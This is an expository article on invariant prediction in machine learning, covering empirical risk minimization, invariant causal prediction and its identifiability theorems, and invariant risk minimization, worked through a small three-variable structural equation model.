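# When Invariances Found in Training Environments Hold in All Environments

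## Training environments, invariant predictors and the question of transfer

Invariant prediction is an approach in statistics and machine learning to building predictors that keep working when conditions change. Ordinary training, known as empirical risk minimization (ERM), pools all the available data and picks the rule with the smallest average error on it. ERM has solid guarantees, but only when new data follow the same distribution as the training data.

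The stock example is a classifier that sorts photographs of cows from those of camels. Most of the cows stand in green pasture and most of the camels in desert, so the classifier can reach a low training error from background colour alone. It will then misclassify a cow on a beach. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) used this example to motivate its method, and *Bayesian Environment Invariant Regression* (2026) still uses it to introduce the problem.

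Their remedy needs data that arrive in separate batches, for example from different countries or laboratories. Each batch is an environment. All environments have the same inputs X and target Y, but each has its own conditions and its own joint distribution of X and Y. Suppose 80% of the cows in one country's photographs stand in pasture, and 90% in another's. The link between background and label then differs between the countries, while the link between the animal's shape and the label stays the same. A method that compares the countries can tell these links apart, which it could not do if all the photographs were shuffled together.

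Comparing two countries is not enough to show whether a relationship that held in both will hold in a third. Two theorems, from 2016 and 2019, give conditions under which it will for linear models, but researchers have only partial answers for nonlinear ones.

### A three-variable example

The example that Arjovsky and colleagues use throughout is small enough to work out by hand. It is a structural equation model (SEM), which gives each variable as a function of its direct causes and an independent noise term:

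X₁ ← noise with variance s
Y ← X₁ + noise with variance s
X₂ ← Y + noise with variance 1

All the noise is Gaussian with mean zero. X₁ is the only causal parent of Y, meaning the only variable in Y's equation, and X₂ is an effect of Y. Each intervention replaces one or more of the equations or noise terms and produces a new environment. The training environments are s = 10 and s = 20.

A least-squares predictor of Y can use X₁, X₂ or both.

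| Features used | Coefficients at s = 10 | Coefficients at s = 20 | Mean squared error at s = 10 and s = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ | 1 | 1 | 10 and 20 |
| X₂ | 0.952 | 0.976 | 0.952 and 0.976 |
| X₁ and X₂ | 0.091 and 0.909 | 0.048 and 0.952 | 0.909 and 0.952 |

Only the regression on X₁ keeps the same coefficient when s changes. The regression on X₂ alone has coefficient 2s/(2s + 1), which depends on s because Y has variance 2s and X₂ has variance 2s + 1. The regression on both features has coefficients 1/(s + 1) on X₁ and s/(s + 1) on X₂. This amounts to treating X₁ and X₂ as two noisy readings of Y, with noise variances s and 1, and weighting each in inverse proportion to its variance. As s increases, weight shifts from X₁ to X₂.

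When the two environments are pooled in equal shares, ERM gives X₁ a weight of 1/16 and X₂ a weight of 15/16, with an average squared error of about 0.94. The regression on X₁ has an average squared error of 15, so it does far worse on the training data. Optimizing for the worst training environment instead of the average does not help either, since Arjovsky and colleagues show that, under mild conditions, this is equivalent to ERM with different weights on the environments.

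If an intervention fixes X₂ at one million, the ERM rule predicts a value near 937,500 whatever Y is, while the regression on X₁ is unaffected.

How much this matters depends on which changes might occur. If only s changed, the ERM rule would have a squared error of (s + 225)/256, compared with s for the invariant rule, so ERM would be the better choice whenever s exceeded about 0.88. The reason to prefer the invariant rule is that X₂'s equation might change or s might become very small. *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection* (2026) similarly notes that when some causal parents are unobserved, invariant methods often do worse than ERM if the associations they discard survive the shift.

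### What has to stay the same

In this literature, a predictor consists of a representation Φ, which turns the inputs into features, and a final rule w, which turns the features into a prediction. Arjovsky and colleagues call the predictor invariant over a set of environments if the same w is optimal on top of Φ in all of them. In the example, a Φ that keeps only X₁ meets this definition, because "multiply by 1" is the best rule at both s = 10 and s = 20. If Φ keeps both features, the predictor is not invariant, because the best weights differ between the two environments.

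The distribution of the features may change freely. The variance of X₁ doubles between the two training environments, so a method that required features to have a stable distribution would discard X₁, the only feature worth keeping.

With squared error, the optimal rule is the conditional mean of Y given the features. If w may be any function, invariance therefore means that the environments agree on this conditional mean at every feature value they share. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) prove this equivalence in full in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* If two environments have no feature values in common, the condition is empty and any representation satisfies it. If w has to be linear, only the least-squares coefficients need to match, which is generally a weaker condition.

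Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2016), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, use a stricter notion of invariance, which requires the whole conditional distribution of Y given the chosen variables, including the noise, to be the same in every environment. Their method, invariant causal prediction (ICP), tests subsets of the variables for this property. In the three-variable example, the mean of Y given X₁ is X₁ in both environments, but the variance around that mean is 10 in one and 20 in the other, so only the conditional mean is invariant. None of the four subsets (no variables, X₁, X₂, both) passes the stricter test in this example.

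*What Environment Invariance Identifies* (Patel, 2026) covers both notions with one criterion based on a kernel, a function that measures the similarity of two values of Y. A linear kernel compares only the means, and a Gaussian kernel compares entire distributions. Patel notes that agreement in the mean is strictly weaker than agreement in distribution. For a yes-or-no label the two are equivalent, because the mean of a 0/1 variable determines its distribution.

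The weaker notion has the advantage that it allows the target's noise level to vary, which is common in real data, and the disadvantage that more predictors satisfy it.

### Which environments count as all of them

Write E_tr for the training environments and E_all for the full set in which the predictor should work. Arjovsky and colleagues define E_all through the interventions they allow on the SEM. An intervention is valid on three conditions:

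- the causal graph stays free of cycles;
- the mean of Y given its causal parents stays the same;
- the variance of Y given its causal parents stays within a finite range.

The requirement on the mean is the invariance itself. If interventions could change Y's equation arbitrarily, no amount of training data would help. The variance is limited because success is measured by the largest error over E_all, and unlimited noise in Y would make that error infinite for every predictor. Peters and colleagues are stricter in their basic setting and allow no intervention on Y, not even on its noise.

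Everything else may change, so E_all is very large. It includes environments with X₂ set to zero or one million, environments with a new equation for X₁, and every value of s up to the ceiling, whether or not anyone will ever observe them. According to Arjovsky and colleagues, a predictor is invariant over E_all exactly when it is the mean of Y given Y's causal parents, and exactly when its worst-case error is as small as possible. In the example, that predictor is Ŷ = X₁, the only linear predictor with finite worst-case error.

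The set of environments can also be defined without a causal graph. *Multi-environment Invariance Learning with Missing Data* (2026) starts from a class of distributions in which the mean of Y given a certain subset of the covariates is always the same linear function, and aims to predict well in any unseen environment from that class.

These results apply only if the training environments lie inside E_all, and a careless split of a dataset can put them outside it. If data from the example at a single s are divided by whether X₂ is positive, Y lies above X₁ on average among the cases with positive X₂, because a high noise term in Y helps make X₂ positive. The mean of Y given X₁ then differs between the two groups, so the split destroys the invariant relation it was meant to reveal. Peters and colleagues show that splitting on a variable is safe if Y has no direct or indirect causal effect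 on it.

### Two sets of predictors

Kamath and colleagues write I(E) for the set of predictors that are invariant over a set of environments E. A rule that is optimal in every environment of E_all is also optimal in every training environment, because E_all includes the training environments, E_tr. So I(E_all) is contained in I(E_tr). But I(E_tr) can also contain predictors that are invariant over E_tr but not over E_all, and the question is when the two sets are equal.

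*Heterogeneous Risk Minimization* (2021) proves that its method finds the most informative invariant representation if the training environments have the same invariances as the full set of environments. The theorem does not establish when this assumption holds. Kamath and colleagues say it is generally impossible to identify the invariant predictors of a broad class of environments from a small range of them, and they look for conditions under which it becomes possible.

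Adding a training environment adds a constraint and removes none. Peters and colleagues state that, under their criterion, the set of plausible coefficient vectors shrinks or stays the same as the set of environments grows. It can stay the same when the environments don't differ. If both training environments have s = 10, for example, all three regressions in the table have the same coefficients in both, so all three count as invariant. Splitting a large dataset into two random halves has the same effect, because both halves follow the same distribution. Peters and colleagues observe that, for Gaussian data in general, every subset of the variables yields an invariant regression when the environments are identical.

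Also requiring low error makes the problem worse in this case. Among the regressions that pass at s = 10, the one on both features, which is the ERM solution, has the lowest error (0.909, against 10 for the regression on X₁). A method that searches for the most accurate invariant predictor will therefore return the ERM solution, which satisfies every invariance condition but will fail as soon as X₂ changes.

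Low error must still be required, because even a predictor that ignores the inputs can be invariant. The null predictor always outputs zero. In the example, Y has mean zero at s = 10 and at s = 20, so zero is the best constant in both environments and the null predictor is invariant in the sense of the conditional mean. An intervention that moves the mean of X₁ to 5 would rule it out, since the best constant would then be 5. But if the final rule is linear and has no intercept, this intervention does not rule out the null predictor, because every linear rule does equally well on a representation that is always zero.

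Sometimes the null predictor is invariant over the full set of environments too. Kamath and colleagues study a family of environments in which Y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, X₁ agrees with Y 75% of the time, and X₂ agrees with Y at a rate that varies across environments. The only two predictors that are invariant over the whole family are one that depends only on X₁ and the null predictor. They can be distinguished only by their losses, which are 0.375 and 0.5 respectively, measured as half the squared error.

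### From training to test in two steps

Arjovsky and colleagues split generalization from training to test into two steps. The first goes from invariance over the training environments, E_tr, to invariance over all environments, E_all. The second goes from invariance over E_all to low error over E_all.

Getting from invariance over all environments to low error is the easier step. Arjovsky and colleagues argue that ordinary error bounds apply to a predictor that is invariant over E_all and accurate in training. However, an invariant predictor's error can still vary between environments. The regression on X₁ has a squared error of s, so it does worse in a noisier environment, even though no other rule based on X₁ would do better there. Because of this variation, training loss can be a poor guide for choosing between invariant predictors. Kamath and colleagues construct a case with two invariant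 predictors in which the one with the lower training loss generalizes worse.

Whether an invariance found in E_tr holds across E_all depends on the choice of training environments, and work from 2026 still frames the problem this way. In *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory, Zhao (2026) writes that the scientific question is whether the chosen environments make the invariant predictor identifiable, meaning that their distributions determine it uniquely. In *Against All Likelihood*, Lopez-Paz (2026) returns to the three-variable example seven years after co-writing the paper that introduced it. Lopez-Paz calls the learning problem "doubly underspecified" because training covers only some of the environments and only finitely many examples from each, and quotes the philosopher Federica Russo as saying that there is no "golden recipe" for choosing environments.

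For the strict notion of invariance over subsets of variables, Patel divides the requirement into two conditions. The environments must differ enough to exclude every subset that contains an effect of Y, and enough to exclude every subset that leaves out a causal parent. Either condition can fail while the other holds. If s stays fixed in the example and only the noise in X₂ changes, the regressions that use X₂ shift and are excluded, but the distribution of Y stays the same, so the empty set of variables still passes. This failure is mild for prediction because leaving out a parent can only raise the error of a subset that contains no effects of Y, so favoring subsets with low error restores X₁. But if the environments fail to exclude an effect of Y, favoring low error selects that effect.

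## Invariant causal prediction and the interventions that make it exact

When several subsets of the variables look invariant in the training environments, ICP selects only the variables that all of these subsets share. This rule limits false selections for any set of training environments, and under certain interventions it recovers the causal parents of Y exactly.

### The assumption and the procedure

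Peters and colleagues build the method on one assumption, which they call Assumption 1. For some vector of coefficients γ*, the target in every training environment e satisfies

Yᵉ = μ + Xᵉγ* + εᵉ

Here μ is a constant and S* is the set of variables with non-zero coefficients in γ*. The noise εᵉ is independent of the variables in S* and has mean zero, finite variance and the same distribution in every environment. The inputs may have any distribution, and it may differ between environments.

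The assumption does not mention causes, but a separate proposition shows that in a linear SEM without cycles, the causal parents of Y satisfy the assumption as long as no intervention acts on Y. Other sets may satisfy it as well, especially if the environments are similar.

For each subset S of the inputs, the null hypothesis is that S could be S*. Under this hypothesis, some coefficient vector with zeros outside S leaves a residual that is independent of the variables in S and has the same distribution in every environment. Only the least-squares coefficients can satisfy this condition, so the regression of Y on S must have the same coefficients and the same residual distribution in every environment.

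ICP then has three steps:

1. Test the null hypothesis at level α for every subset S, from the empty set to the full set of inputs.
2. Output the intersection of all subsets that the test does not reject.
3. For each of these subsets, compute a confidence region for its regression coefficients from the pooled data, and report the union of the regions.

Peters and colleagues propose two tests for the first step. One fits the regression on all environments except one, predicts Y in the environment left out, and checks whether the errors are larger than expected by chance. This test is exact when the noise is Gaussian. The other test is faster but approximate. It fits a single regression to the pooled data and compares the mean and variance of the residuals across environments. Neither test requires knowing which variables the interventions acted on.

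To illustrate the procedure, we change the three-variable example so that Y's noise has variance 1 in every environment. In a baseline environment, X₁ and the noise in X₂ also have variance 1. Environment A raises the variance of X₁ to 4, and environment B raises the variance of the noise in X₂ to 4.

| Subset | Baseline | Environment A | Environment B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No variables | residual variance 2 | residual variance 5 | residual variance 2 |
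| X₁ | coefficient 1, residual variance 1 | coefficient 1, residual variance 1 | coefficient 1, residual variance 1 |
| X₂ | coefficient 0.667, residual variance 0.667 | coefficient 0.833, residual variance 0.833 | coefficient 0.333, residual variance 1.333 |
| X₁ and X₂ | coefficients 0.5 and 0.5, residual variance 0.5 | coefficients 0.5 and 0.5, residual variance 0.5 | coefficients 0.8 and 0.2, residual variance 0.8 |

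Given unlimited data from the baseline and A, the subsets {X₁} and {X₁, X₂} pass, so ICP returns their intersection, {X₁}. With the baseline and B, the empty set and {X₁} pass, so ICP returns the empty set. With all three environments, only {X₁} passes.

### The guarantee and its proof

Theorem 1 of Peters and colleagues assumes that each test rejects a true null hypothesis with probability at most α. The output of ICP then lies within S* with probability at least 1 − α.

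The guarantee holds because the null hypothesis is true for S*, so the test accepts S* with probability at least 1 − α. When it does, S* is one of the sets being intersected, so the intersection contains only variables in S*.

Nothing else in the procedure can weaken this guarantee. If the tests wrongly accept other subsets, the intersection can only shrink. Bühlmann notes in his lecture slides on the method, *Inhomogenous large-scale data*, that ICP therefore needs no correction for multiple testing, even though it may run thousands of tests. The bound is the same even if the environments are few, nearly identical or produced by unknown interventions.

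The guarantee for the coefficients is slightly weaker, with the reported region covering γ* with probability at least 1 − 2α. The region misses γ* only if the test rejects S* or the confidence region computed for S* misses γ*, and each happens with probability at most α.

With unlimited data, S* always passes, so the output contains only variables in S*. If S* is the set of parents, the output equals S* exactly when every passing subset contains all the parents. ICP therefore requires only one of Patel's two conditions on the environments, the one that excludes subsets with a missing parent. A passing subset can contain an effect of Y, as the pair X₁ and X₂ does in the baseline and A, without changing the output, because the intersection removes the effect.

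Theorem 1 is about which variables ICP selects and does not extend to predictions made from them. If ICP leaves out a parent of Y, the regression of Y on the selected variables can change between environments, even between the training environments. A predictor that works in all environments needs the full set of parents.

### Why the output can be empty

ICP's output can be empty, in which case it contains no false selections. With a single environment, or several identical ones, the distribution of Y is the same throughout, so the empty set passes and the output is empty. The output is also empty if two subsets with no variable in common both pass. This could happen when two inputs are near copies of each other, so that either can replace the other.

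Sometimes no subset passes, as in the original three-variable example, where Y's noise varies with s. In that case, Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen define the intersection as empty in *Causal inference by using invariant prediction* (2016), the journal version of the paper.

With limited data, the tests also fail to reject many wrong subsets. In the discussion printed with Peters and colleagues' paper, Wenliang Pan and Canhong Wen report a simulation with ten Gaussian inputs, three of them parents of Y. ICP found fewer parents as the correlation between neighboring inputs rose from 0 to 0.5 and then to 0.9.

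Many subsets can pass the invariance test. Peters and colleagues used records of 4,739 pupils from about 1,100 US high schools to ask which of 13 attributes cause a pupil to obtain a bachelor's degree. They formed two environments by splitting the pupils at the median distance to the nearest four-year college, 10 miles. Of the 8,192 possible subsets of attributes, 1,565 passed. Only the pupil's achievement test score and whether the father lacked a college degree had 90% confidence intervals that excluded zero.

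Debopam Bhattacharya and Oliver Linton, also writing in the discussion of Peters and colleagues, objected to the split itself. Labor economists have long used distance to college in their models because they assume it affects attendance. If distance affects attendance directly, the split changes Y's equation, and Assumption 1 fails for Y's parents.

Testing every subset takes a lot of computation, because the number of subsets doubles with each additional input. ICP can stop once the intersection is empty, so it often finishes quickly when it identifies no parents. To reduce the computation when it does identify some, Peters and colleagues suggest first cutting the inputs to a short list with a standard selection method such as the lasso, a regression that sets many coefficients to zero. If the short list contains all the parents with probability at least 1 − α, the output contains only parents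 with probability at least 1 − 2α.

### Interventions that identify all the parents

Theorem 2 gives conditions under which ICP misses nothing. It applies to linear Gaussian SEMs without cycles in which all variables are observed. One environment is observational, meaning that it contains no intervention, and Y's equation and noise are the same in all environments. Given unlimited data, the output of ICP is exactly the set of parents of Y if any one of these conditions holds:

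- (i) **Do-interventions.** For each input there is an environment that fixes this input alone, at a value different from its observational mean.
- (ii) **Noise interventions.** For each input there is an environment that changes the noise of this input alone. The intervention either multiplies the noise by an independent factor A, where the mean of A² is finite and not equal to 1, or adds an independent term whose mean is not zero or whose variance is positive and finite.
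- (iii) **Simultaneous noise interventions.** There is one further environment, which multiplies the noise of every input by its own random factor. The factors are independent of each other and of everything else, and each has a probability density and a finite mean square. The coefficients in the inputs' equations may change as well.

Conditions (i) and (ii) require a separate intervention on every input, which is rarely practical when there are many. Condition (iii) needs only two environments. Peters and colleagues have in mind experiments that cannot precisely control which variables they affect, such as gene knockouts that also disturb other genes. They describe the interventional environment in (iii) as many such experiments pooled into a single dataset.

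In the three-variable example, environments A and B are noise interventions on X₁ and X₂, each with a factor of 2. Together with the baseline, they satisfy condition (ii), so only X₁ passes when ICP uses all three environments.

### The proof by the youngest wrong variable

The proof for do-interventions assumes that a subset passes with a wrong coefficient vector and derives a contradiction. Call the vector b, and let d = γ* − b be its error. Substituting Y's equation into the residual Y − Xb gives

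residual = d₁X₁ + … + d_pX_p + ε

At least one of the errors d is not zero. Because the graph has no cycles, the inputs with non-zero errors include a "youngest" one, X_k, which has no directed path to any of the others.

We can compare the observational environment with the one that fixes X_k alone at a value a. The other inputs with non-zero errors are not descendants of X_k, so the intervention does not affect them, and it does not affect ε either. Only the term d_kX_k changes, so the mean of the residual shifts by d_k times the difference between a and the observational mean of X_k. Neither factor is zero, so the residual's mean differs between the two environments, and the subset cannot have passed.

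For noise interventions, the proof also writes the residual as a weighted sum of the variables' independent noise terms. The noise of X_k has weight d_k because X_k does not influence any other input with a non-zero error. Multiplying this noise by A changes the residual's variance by d_k² × (noise variance) × (E[A²] − 1), which is not zero. Adding a term to the noise shifts the residual's mean or increases its variance.

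The pair X₁ and X₂ shows why the choice of a youngest variable matters. X₂ is the youngest because X₁ influences it through Y. The baseline coefficients are 0.5 and 0.5, while the true ones are 1 and 0, so the errors are 0.5 and −0.5. The residual is 0.5X₁ − 0.5X₂ + ε. Since X₂ is X₁ plus ε plus its own noise, X₁ cancels out, leaving half of ε minus half of the noise in X₂. Changing X₁ therefore cannot reveal the error. Raising the variance of the noise in X₂ from 1 to 4 increases the residual variance from 0.5 to 1.25, so B reveals it.

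Conditions (i) and (ii) lead to a contradiction in means or variances alone. No step of the argument requires Gaussian noise, even though the theorem assumes it. Condition (iii) is different, because all the noise terms change at once and their effects on the variance may offset each other. Here the proof compares whole distributions:

- In the observational environment the residual is Gaussian. If the subset passes, the residual is also Gaussian in the second environment.
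- There it is the sum of two independent parts: the noise of X_k multiplied by d_k and by the random factor A, and everything else. By Cramér's theorem, if a sum of two independent variables is Gaussian, both variables are Gaussian. So the product of A and the noise of X_k is Gaussian.
- For a Gaussian variable with mean zero, the mean fourth power is three times the square of the variance. This holds for the original noise and for the product only if the mean of A⁴ equals the square of the mean of A², which makes A² a constant.
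- A factor with a probability density cannot have a constant square, so the subset cannot have passed.

Peters and colleagues add that all three parts of the theorem remain correct if the test compares only coefficients and residual variances. One of their own counterexamples contradicts this for part (iii). Let X be the only input and the only parent of Y, with Y = X + ε and both noise terms standard Gaussian. In the second environment, the noise of X is multiplied by a factor drawn uniformly between 0 and √3, which has a density and a mean square of 1. Y then has variance 2 in both environments, so a test of variances accepts the empty set. But the distributions of Y differ, since the mean of Y⁴ is 12 in the first environment and 14.4 in the second. Part (iii) therefore needs either a comparison of full distributions or an extra requirement on the factors.

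For (i) and (ii), the proof establishes more than the theorem's conclusion that the passing subsets have exactly the parents in common. It applies to any wrong coefficient vector, including one from a subset that contains all the parents and some other variable, so every passing subset must have the true coefficients γ*, with zeros for any extra variables. Every invariance of this kind in the training environments therefore also holds under all further interventions that leave Y's equation and noise alone. The theorem's conclusion alone does not guarantee this. In the baseline and A, the passing subsets have exactly the parent X₁ in common, but the predictor 0.5X₁ + 0.5X₂ also passes, and it will fail when X₂ changes.

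### A cancellation that defeats the method

The requirement that do-interventions avoid the mean may look like a technicality, but the theorem is false without it. Peters and colleagues give this example, in which Y has parents X₂ and X₃:

X₂ ← ε₂
X₃ ← −X₂ + ε₃
Y ← X₂ + X₃ + ε

The noise terms ε₂ and ε₃ have mean zero and the same distribution. (The paper mistakenly gives the set of parents as {1, 2}, although it also calls Y X₁.) One environment is observational, one fixes X₂ at 0, and one fixes X₃ at 0. So every input has its own intervention, but each intervention sets the variable to its mean.

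In the observational environment, the direct effect of X₂ on Y (+1) cancels its effect through X₃ (−1), so Y = ε₃ + ε. Fixing X₂ at 0 also gives Y = ε₃ + ε, and fixing X₃ at 0 gives Y = ε₂ + ε. Since ε₂ and ε₃ have the same distribution, Y has the same distribution in all three environments. The empty set therefore passes the invariance test, so ICP returns the empty set.

Moving X₂ to another value would not help, because if X₂ is 1, then X₃ is −1 + ε₃ and Y is still ε₃ + ε. Fixing X₃ at 1 does help, because the mean of Y becomes 1. This agrees with the proof, since for the empty set both coefficients are wrong and X₃ is the youngest variable with a wrong coefficient.

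The example depends on parameters that happen to make X₂ and Y independent in the observational data, even though X₂ is a cause of Y. The faithfulness assumption, under which the data contain no independences beyond those the causal graph implies, rules out such cases. If the non-zero coefficients and noise variances come from a continuous distribution, exact violations of faithfulness have probability zero, though near-violations can still cause problems in finite data. The guarantee in Theorem 1 does not rely on faithfulness, and when effects cancel, ICP misses parents but does not select false ones.

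Faithfulness also limits the error when hidden variables violate Assumption 1. Peters and colleagues prove that, under faithfulness and with unlimited data, ICP still returns only direct or indirect causes of Y. In their example, X₁ causes X₂, X₂ causes Y, and a hidden variable affects both X₂ and Y. If the interventions act only on X₁, the subset {X₂} fails the invariance test, while {X₁} and {X₁, X₂} pass. ICP therefore returns X₁, an indirect cause. This error is mild for causal discovery but can be serious for prediction, because an intervention that fixes X₂ stops X₁ from affecting Y and makes the regression on X₁ wrong.

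### When one intervention is enough

Most problems do not require an intervention on every input. Theorem 3 concerns linear Gaussian SEMs whose non-zero parameters come from a continuous distribution, and it needs only two environments, one observational and one with an intervention on a single variable. This variable must be a youngest parent of Y, meaning a parent with no directed path to any other parent, and every other parent must have an edge into it. The intervention may fix the variable at a value other than its mean, scale its noise so that the variance changes, or shift the mean of its noise. ICP then outputs the full set of parents with probability one. The user does not need to know which variable the intervention acted on.

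The proof considers a subset that passes although it leaves out a parent. If the youngest parent appears in the residual with non-zero weight, the intervention changes the residual's distribution, as in the proof of Theorem 2. The weight could be zero only if the youngest parent were independent of the part of Y that it does not contribute, given the other variables in the subset that are not its descendants. But the missing parent influences both the youngest parent and Y, so this independence would violate faithfulness, which has probability zero here.

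In the three-variable example, X₁ is the only parent and therefore the youngest parent, so the baseline and A satisfy the conditions of Theorem 3, and ICP correctly returns X₁. But the theorem does not exclude the predictor 0.5X₁ + 0.5X₂, which has half the squared error of the correct predictor in both environments. One intervention on a parent is enough to find the parents by intersection, but making every training invariance hold in all environments also requires interventions on the effects of Y.

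According to Peters and colleagues, intervening on descendants of Y only rules out those variables as parents, and intervening on a variable that is independent of all the others is of no use. They present their theorems as sufficient conditions and expect that there are more. Opening the discussion of their paper, Peter Thwaites questioned how likely it is that unknown interventions belong to the listed types. He asked for results on a wider class, including interventions that set one variable as a function of others, such as a rule that switches on a sprinkler depending on the season and the rain.

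Philip Dawid raised a more basic difficulty in the same discussion, using a five-variable example from the paper. The parents of Y are X₂ and X₄, and X₅ affects Y through X₄. Suppose we have data from an observational environment and from one with interventions on X₂ and X₃. Both {X₂, X₄} and {X₂, X₅} pass. A later intervention on X₄ can change the relationship between Y and {X₂, X₅}, and we can't detect this from the two training environments. Dawid concluded that, without strong additional assumptions, we aren't justified in supposing that invariances found in some environments will persist in an entirely new one.

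Theorem 2 does not contradict Dawid. It assumes that Y's equation stays the same and requires an intervention on each input, but Dawid's example has no intervention on X₄ or X₅. In that example, ICP would return at most X₂, the only variable in both subsets. That selection is correct, but it omits X₄, which a predictor for all environments would need.

### Simulations and gene deletions

Peters and colleagues tested ICP on simulated data in 100 settings, with 1,000 datasets for each. Each setting used a random linear Gaussian SEM with 5 to 40 variables, 100 to 500 observational samples, and up to 500 interventional samples. In some settings the interventions could also act on Y, which violates Assumption 1. ICP used only two environments, observational and interventional, and no information about where the interventions had acted.

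ICP kept the probability of selecting any false parent at or below about 5%, which was the target. All the other methods, including ordinary regression and two algorithms that search for the best-scoring causal graph (GES and GIES), had error rates that reached 40% or more.

ICP did less well at recovering the exact set of parents. It was best in 23 of the 100 settings, compared with 54 for LiNGAM, which infers causal direction from non-Gaussian noise. The simulated noise was Gaussian within each environment, but pooling two environments with different noise produces a non-Gaussian mixture, which LiNGAM can use. No theory justifies applying LiNGAM to pooled interventional data. GIES was best in 14 settings when given the intervention targets, and GES in 3. A user who wants the most complete answer on average may therefore prefer LiNGAM, while ICP suits a user who most needs to avoid false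 causes.

The test on real data used measurements of the activity of 6,170 yeast genes, with 160 samples of ordinary yeast and 1,479 samples from strains that each lack one gene. Peters and colleagues took each gene in turn as the target and used ICP to look for genes that affect its activity. The ordinary samples formed one environment and the pooled deletion strains formed the other. They held out a third of the strains at a time so they could check each predicted cause against a deletion that ICP had not used. Bühlmann describes the task as predicting observations from new probability distributions, so it directly tests transfer to new environments.

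To keep the search feasible, Peters and colleagues first selected ten candidate causes for each target and then tested subsets of at most three. They counted a predicted effect as correct if deleting the cause moved the target's activity into the top or bottom 1% of its range in ordinary yeast. About 9.2% of all pairs meet this standard, so random guessing would be right at that rate.

ICP predicted eight effects that could be checked against the held-out deletions, and six were correct. Eight random guesses would have less than a 0.1% chance of including more than four correct ones. Each rival method got one or two of its eight top-ranked pairs right, no better than chance. When Peters and colleagues instead selected the candidates with the lasso, five of ICP's eight predictions were correct. When they accepted models that fitted the data less well, ICP made 21 predictions, and nine were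 correct.

ICP made only eight predictions in a search over 6,170 genes, as expected from a conservative method with a strict correction for the number of targets. Peters and colleagues also think the data probably violate the assumptions of linearity and no strong hidden variables. The check does not distinguish direct causes from indirect ones, because deleting an indirect cause can also push the target's activity into the extremes. The six successes therefore show that ICP found real causes whose effects carried over to unseen deletions, but not that these causes were direct or that it found all of a target's direct causes.

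## The linear general-position theorem of Arjovsky and colleagues

ICP chooses among subsets of the observed variables, so it is poorly suited to data such as photographs. A cow occupies different pixels in different pictures, so no fixed subset of pixels has a stable relationship with the label. Arjovsky's thesis, *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* (2021), treats this as a more serious drawback than the computation ICP requires or its use of hypothesis tests, which can reject every useful predictor when the model is slightly wrong.

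Invariant risk minimization (IRM) searches over representations of the inputs rather than subsets of them. For the linear case, Arjovsky and colleagues prove that a predictor invariant across the training environments is invariant across all environments, provided the training environments differ in enough directions.

### The IRM objective and its practical form

IRM chooses the representation Φ and the final rule w together:

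minimize the sum of Rᵉ(w∘Φ) over the training environments e
subject to w being an optimal final rule on top of Φ in every training environment

Here Rᵉ is the expected loss in environment e, and w∘Φ is the predictor that applies Φ and then w. The constraint is the definition of an invariant predictor, and minimizing the sum selects the most accurate predictor that satisfies it. Without the constraint, the objective is ERM.

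This problem is hard to solve directly because each constraint contains its own minimization, whose solution changes with Φ. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore replace the constraints with a penalty for how far w is from optimal in each environment.

The squared distance between w and the environment's own least-squares weights, though the obvious penalty, can increase as Φ approaches an invariant representation. In the three-variable example, let Φ pass on X₁ and c times X₂, and let w = (1, 0), so that the prediction is always X₁. At s = 10, the least-squares weights on these two features are 0.091 and 0.909/c. The squared distance from w is about 1.7 when c = 1 and about 83 when c = 0.1, and it grows without limit as c approaches zero. At c = 0, where Φ discards X₂ and becomes invariant, the distance drops to zero. Gradient descent would therefore move Φ away from the invariant representation.

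The alternative is to measure how far w is from satisfying the least-squares equations:

‖E[Φ(X)Φ(X)ᵀ]w − E[Φ(X)Y]‖²

In the same example this penalty equals 100c², which falls smoothly to zero.

One loophole remains. Dividing Φ by a large number and multiplying w by the same number leaves the predictions unchanged but shrinks the penalty. Fixing w closes the loophole, and it costs nothing because Φ can absorb any invertible transformation of the features. In the linear case w can even be the single number 1, so that Φ outputs the prediction itself. The result is the practical objective, IRMv1:

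minimize the sum over e of Rᵉ(Φ) + λ · ‖∇Rᵉ(w · Φ)‖², with the gradient taken with respect to w at w = 1

The constant λ sets the weight of invariance relative to training error. With a convex loss, the gradient is zero when the error in environment e cannot be reduced by multiplying all predictions by the same factor.

### Invariance as an orthogonality condition

Theorem 4 of Arjovsky and colleagues shows that rescaling the predictions is a sufficient test of invariance for linear predictors, even though it varies only one number.

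A linear representation is a matrix Φ with d columns, one for each input, and a linear final rule is a vector w. Together they predict vᵀX, where v = Φᵀw. The theorem assumes that the loss in each environment is a convex and differentiable function of v. Then some Φ and w with w optimal in every environment produce v exactly when

vᵀ∇Rᵉ(v) = 0 for every environment e

In other words, v must be orthogonal to the gradient of the risk at v in every environment. A matrix Φ works for a given v if and only if its null space (the directions Φ maps to zero) is orthogonal to v and contains all the gradients.

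The proof starts from the chain rule, which gives Φ∇Rᵉ(v) as the derivative of the risk with respect to w. For a convex risk, w is optimal exactly when this derivative is zero, that is, when the gradient ∇Rᵉ(v) lies in the null space of Φ. The vector v = Φᵀw is a combination of the rows of Φ, so it is orthogonal to the null space and therefore to the gradient. Conversely, if v is orthogonal to all the gradients, we can choose a Φ whose null space is the span of the gradients. Then v is a combination of the rows of Φ, and the corresponding w is optimal in every environment.

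Representations of different ranks can produce the same v. The simplest has a single row, v itself, with w = 1. IRMv1 uses this form, and its penalty is the square of vᵀ∇Rᵉ(v). The highest-rank representation that makes v invariant discards only the directions of the gradients at v, so its rank is d minus the number of linearly independent gradients. This maximum rank matters for the transfer theorem.

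Under squared loss, the condition for each environment becomes

vᵀE[XXᵀ]v = vᵀE[XY]

If E[XXᵀ] is invertible, the solutions form an ellipsoid that passes through the origin. A linear predictor is invariant when it lies on the ellipsoids of all the environments. In the three-variable example the ellipsoids are ellipses, with the equation

s(v₁² + 2v₁v₂ + 2v₂² − v₁ − 2v₂) + v₂² = 0

For this to hold at two different values of s, both the bracket and v₂² must be zero. So v₂ is 0, and v₁ is 0 or 1. The two ellipses therefore meet at only two points, the null predictor and the correct predictor X₁.

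When there are fewer environments than inputs, the ellipsoids generally meet in a continuum of points, so infinitely many predictors are invariant in training. The solutions can also form several separate pieces, one of which contains the null predictor. The optimization problem is therefore not convex, and the outcome can depend on where the search starts.

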